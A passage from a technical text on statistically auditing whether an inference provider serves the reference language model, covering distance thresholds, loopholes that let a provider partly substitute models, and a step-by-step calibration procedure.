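A test that accepts any distribution within 0.2 of the reference in l1 distance, or 0.1 in TV, must accept a provider that sends 10% of requests to any other model. If the other model is a quantized copy at a TV distance of 0.5 from the reference, the provider can use it for 20% of requests and still pass.

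A model can pass at the same accept threshold even if 10% of its replies do something the reference never does. A TV distance of 0.001 still allows one such reply in 1,000, or 1,000 a day for a service that handles a million requests daily. For a rare but very dangerous behavior, the auditor needs a separate test that looks for it directly.

Because the distance is an average over prompts, a TV tolerance of 0.01 on 1,000 equally likely prompts would let a provider replace the model completely on ten of them. To protect every prompt, the auditor has to test each one separately. Testing 25 prompts separately takes 1,382 texts per prompt, or about 35,000 in all, compared with 738 for a single test on a mix of prompts. These counts assume exact token probabilities, l1 thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and a total failure probability of 5%.

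### Setting the two thresholds

The auditor should set the accept threshold from measurements of honest copies and the reject threshold from the harm they want to exclude. If a behavior becomes more frequent by h or more, the TV distance is at least h, so the l1 distance is at least 2h. A test that must catch every such increase therefore needs an l1 reject threshold of at most 2h. For example, catching a rise of five percentage points in insecure code requires a threshold of at most 0.1.

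This calculation depends on which prompts are in the test. If only 10% of the prompts ask for code, a five-point rise on those prompts is only half a point overall, and the reject threshold has to be 0.01. The auditor can keep the threshold at 0.1 by testing the coding prompts on their own.

An auditor who can run the reference model could calibrate a test as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, reply length, temperature, number of candidates per token and serving conditions, including the batch size. Price and colleagues recommend reporting distances together with such conditions.
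2. Decide which copies count as honest. These might be the reference weights on each program and type of GPU that a provider may use, under both light and heavy load.
3. Compare the reference with an independent copy of itself, and average more readings until the self-noise floor is small compared with the intended gap between the thresholds.
4. Measure the distance from the reference to each honest copy. Set ε1 above the largest one, with a margin for sampling error.
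5. Choose ε2 from the harm to be excluded, and check that it is larger than ε1.
6. Try the test on new honest copies and on deliberately altered ones, such as a 4-bit version.

Step 5 can fail. If both vLLM and SGLang count as honest, the story prompt requires an accept threshold of about 1.25 in l1, after allowing for sampling error. The test must then accept a provider that sends 62% of requests to a different model, and a reject threshold of 0.1 is impossible.

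Shorter replies make the problem easier. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the distance at a near-tie was 0.03 in TV, or 0.06 in l1. Accept and reject thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 could therefore be realistic for one-token answers, although the auditor would still need to measure how far apart honest copies are on the actual questions.

For long replies, the auditor can instead require the provider to use a particular program and settings. SGLang has a mode that makes results independent of the batch size. This mode gave the same output in all 50 of LMSYS's trials, but it was about 34% slower on average in 2025. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers made vLLM and a separate training program, TorchTitan, produce bitwise identical numbers, with a KL divergence of exactly zero. Honest copies can match exactly, so how much tolerance they need depends partly on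 how much speed a provider will give up.

Before seeing the results, the auditor should decide which copies count as honest. If a provider can later add copies that use unusual hardware or settings, it can widen the tolerance until its own service passes.
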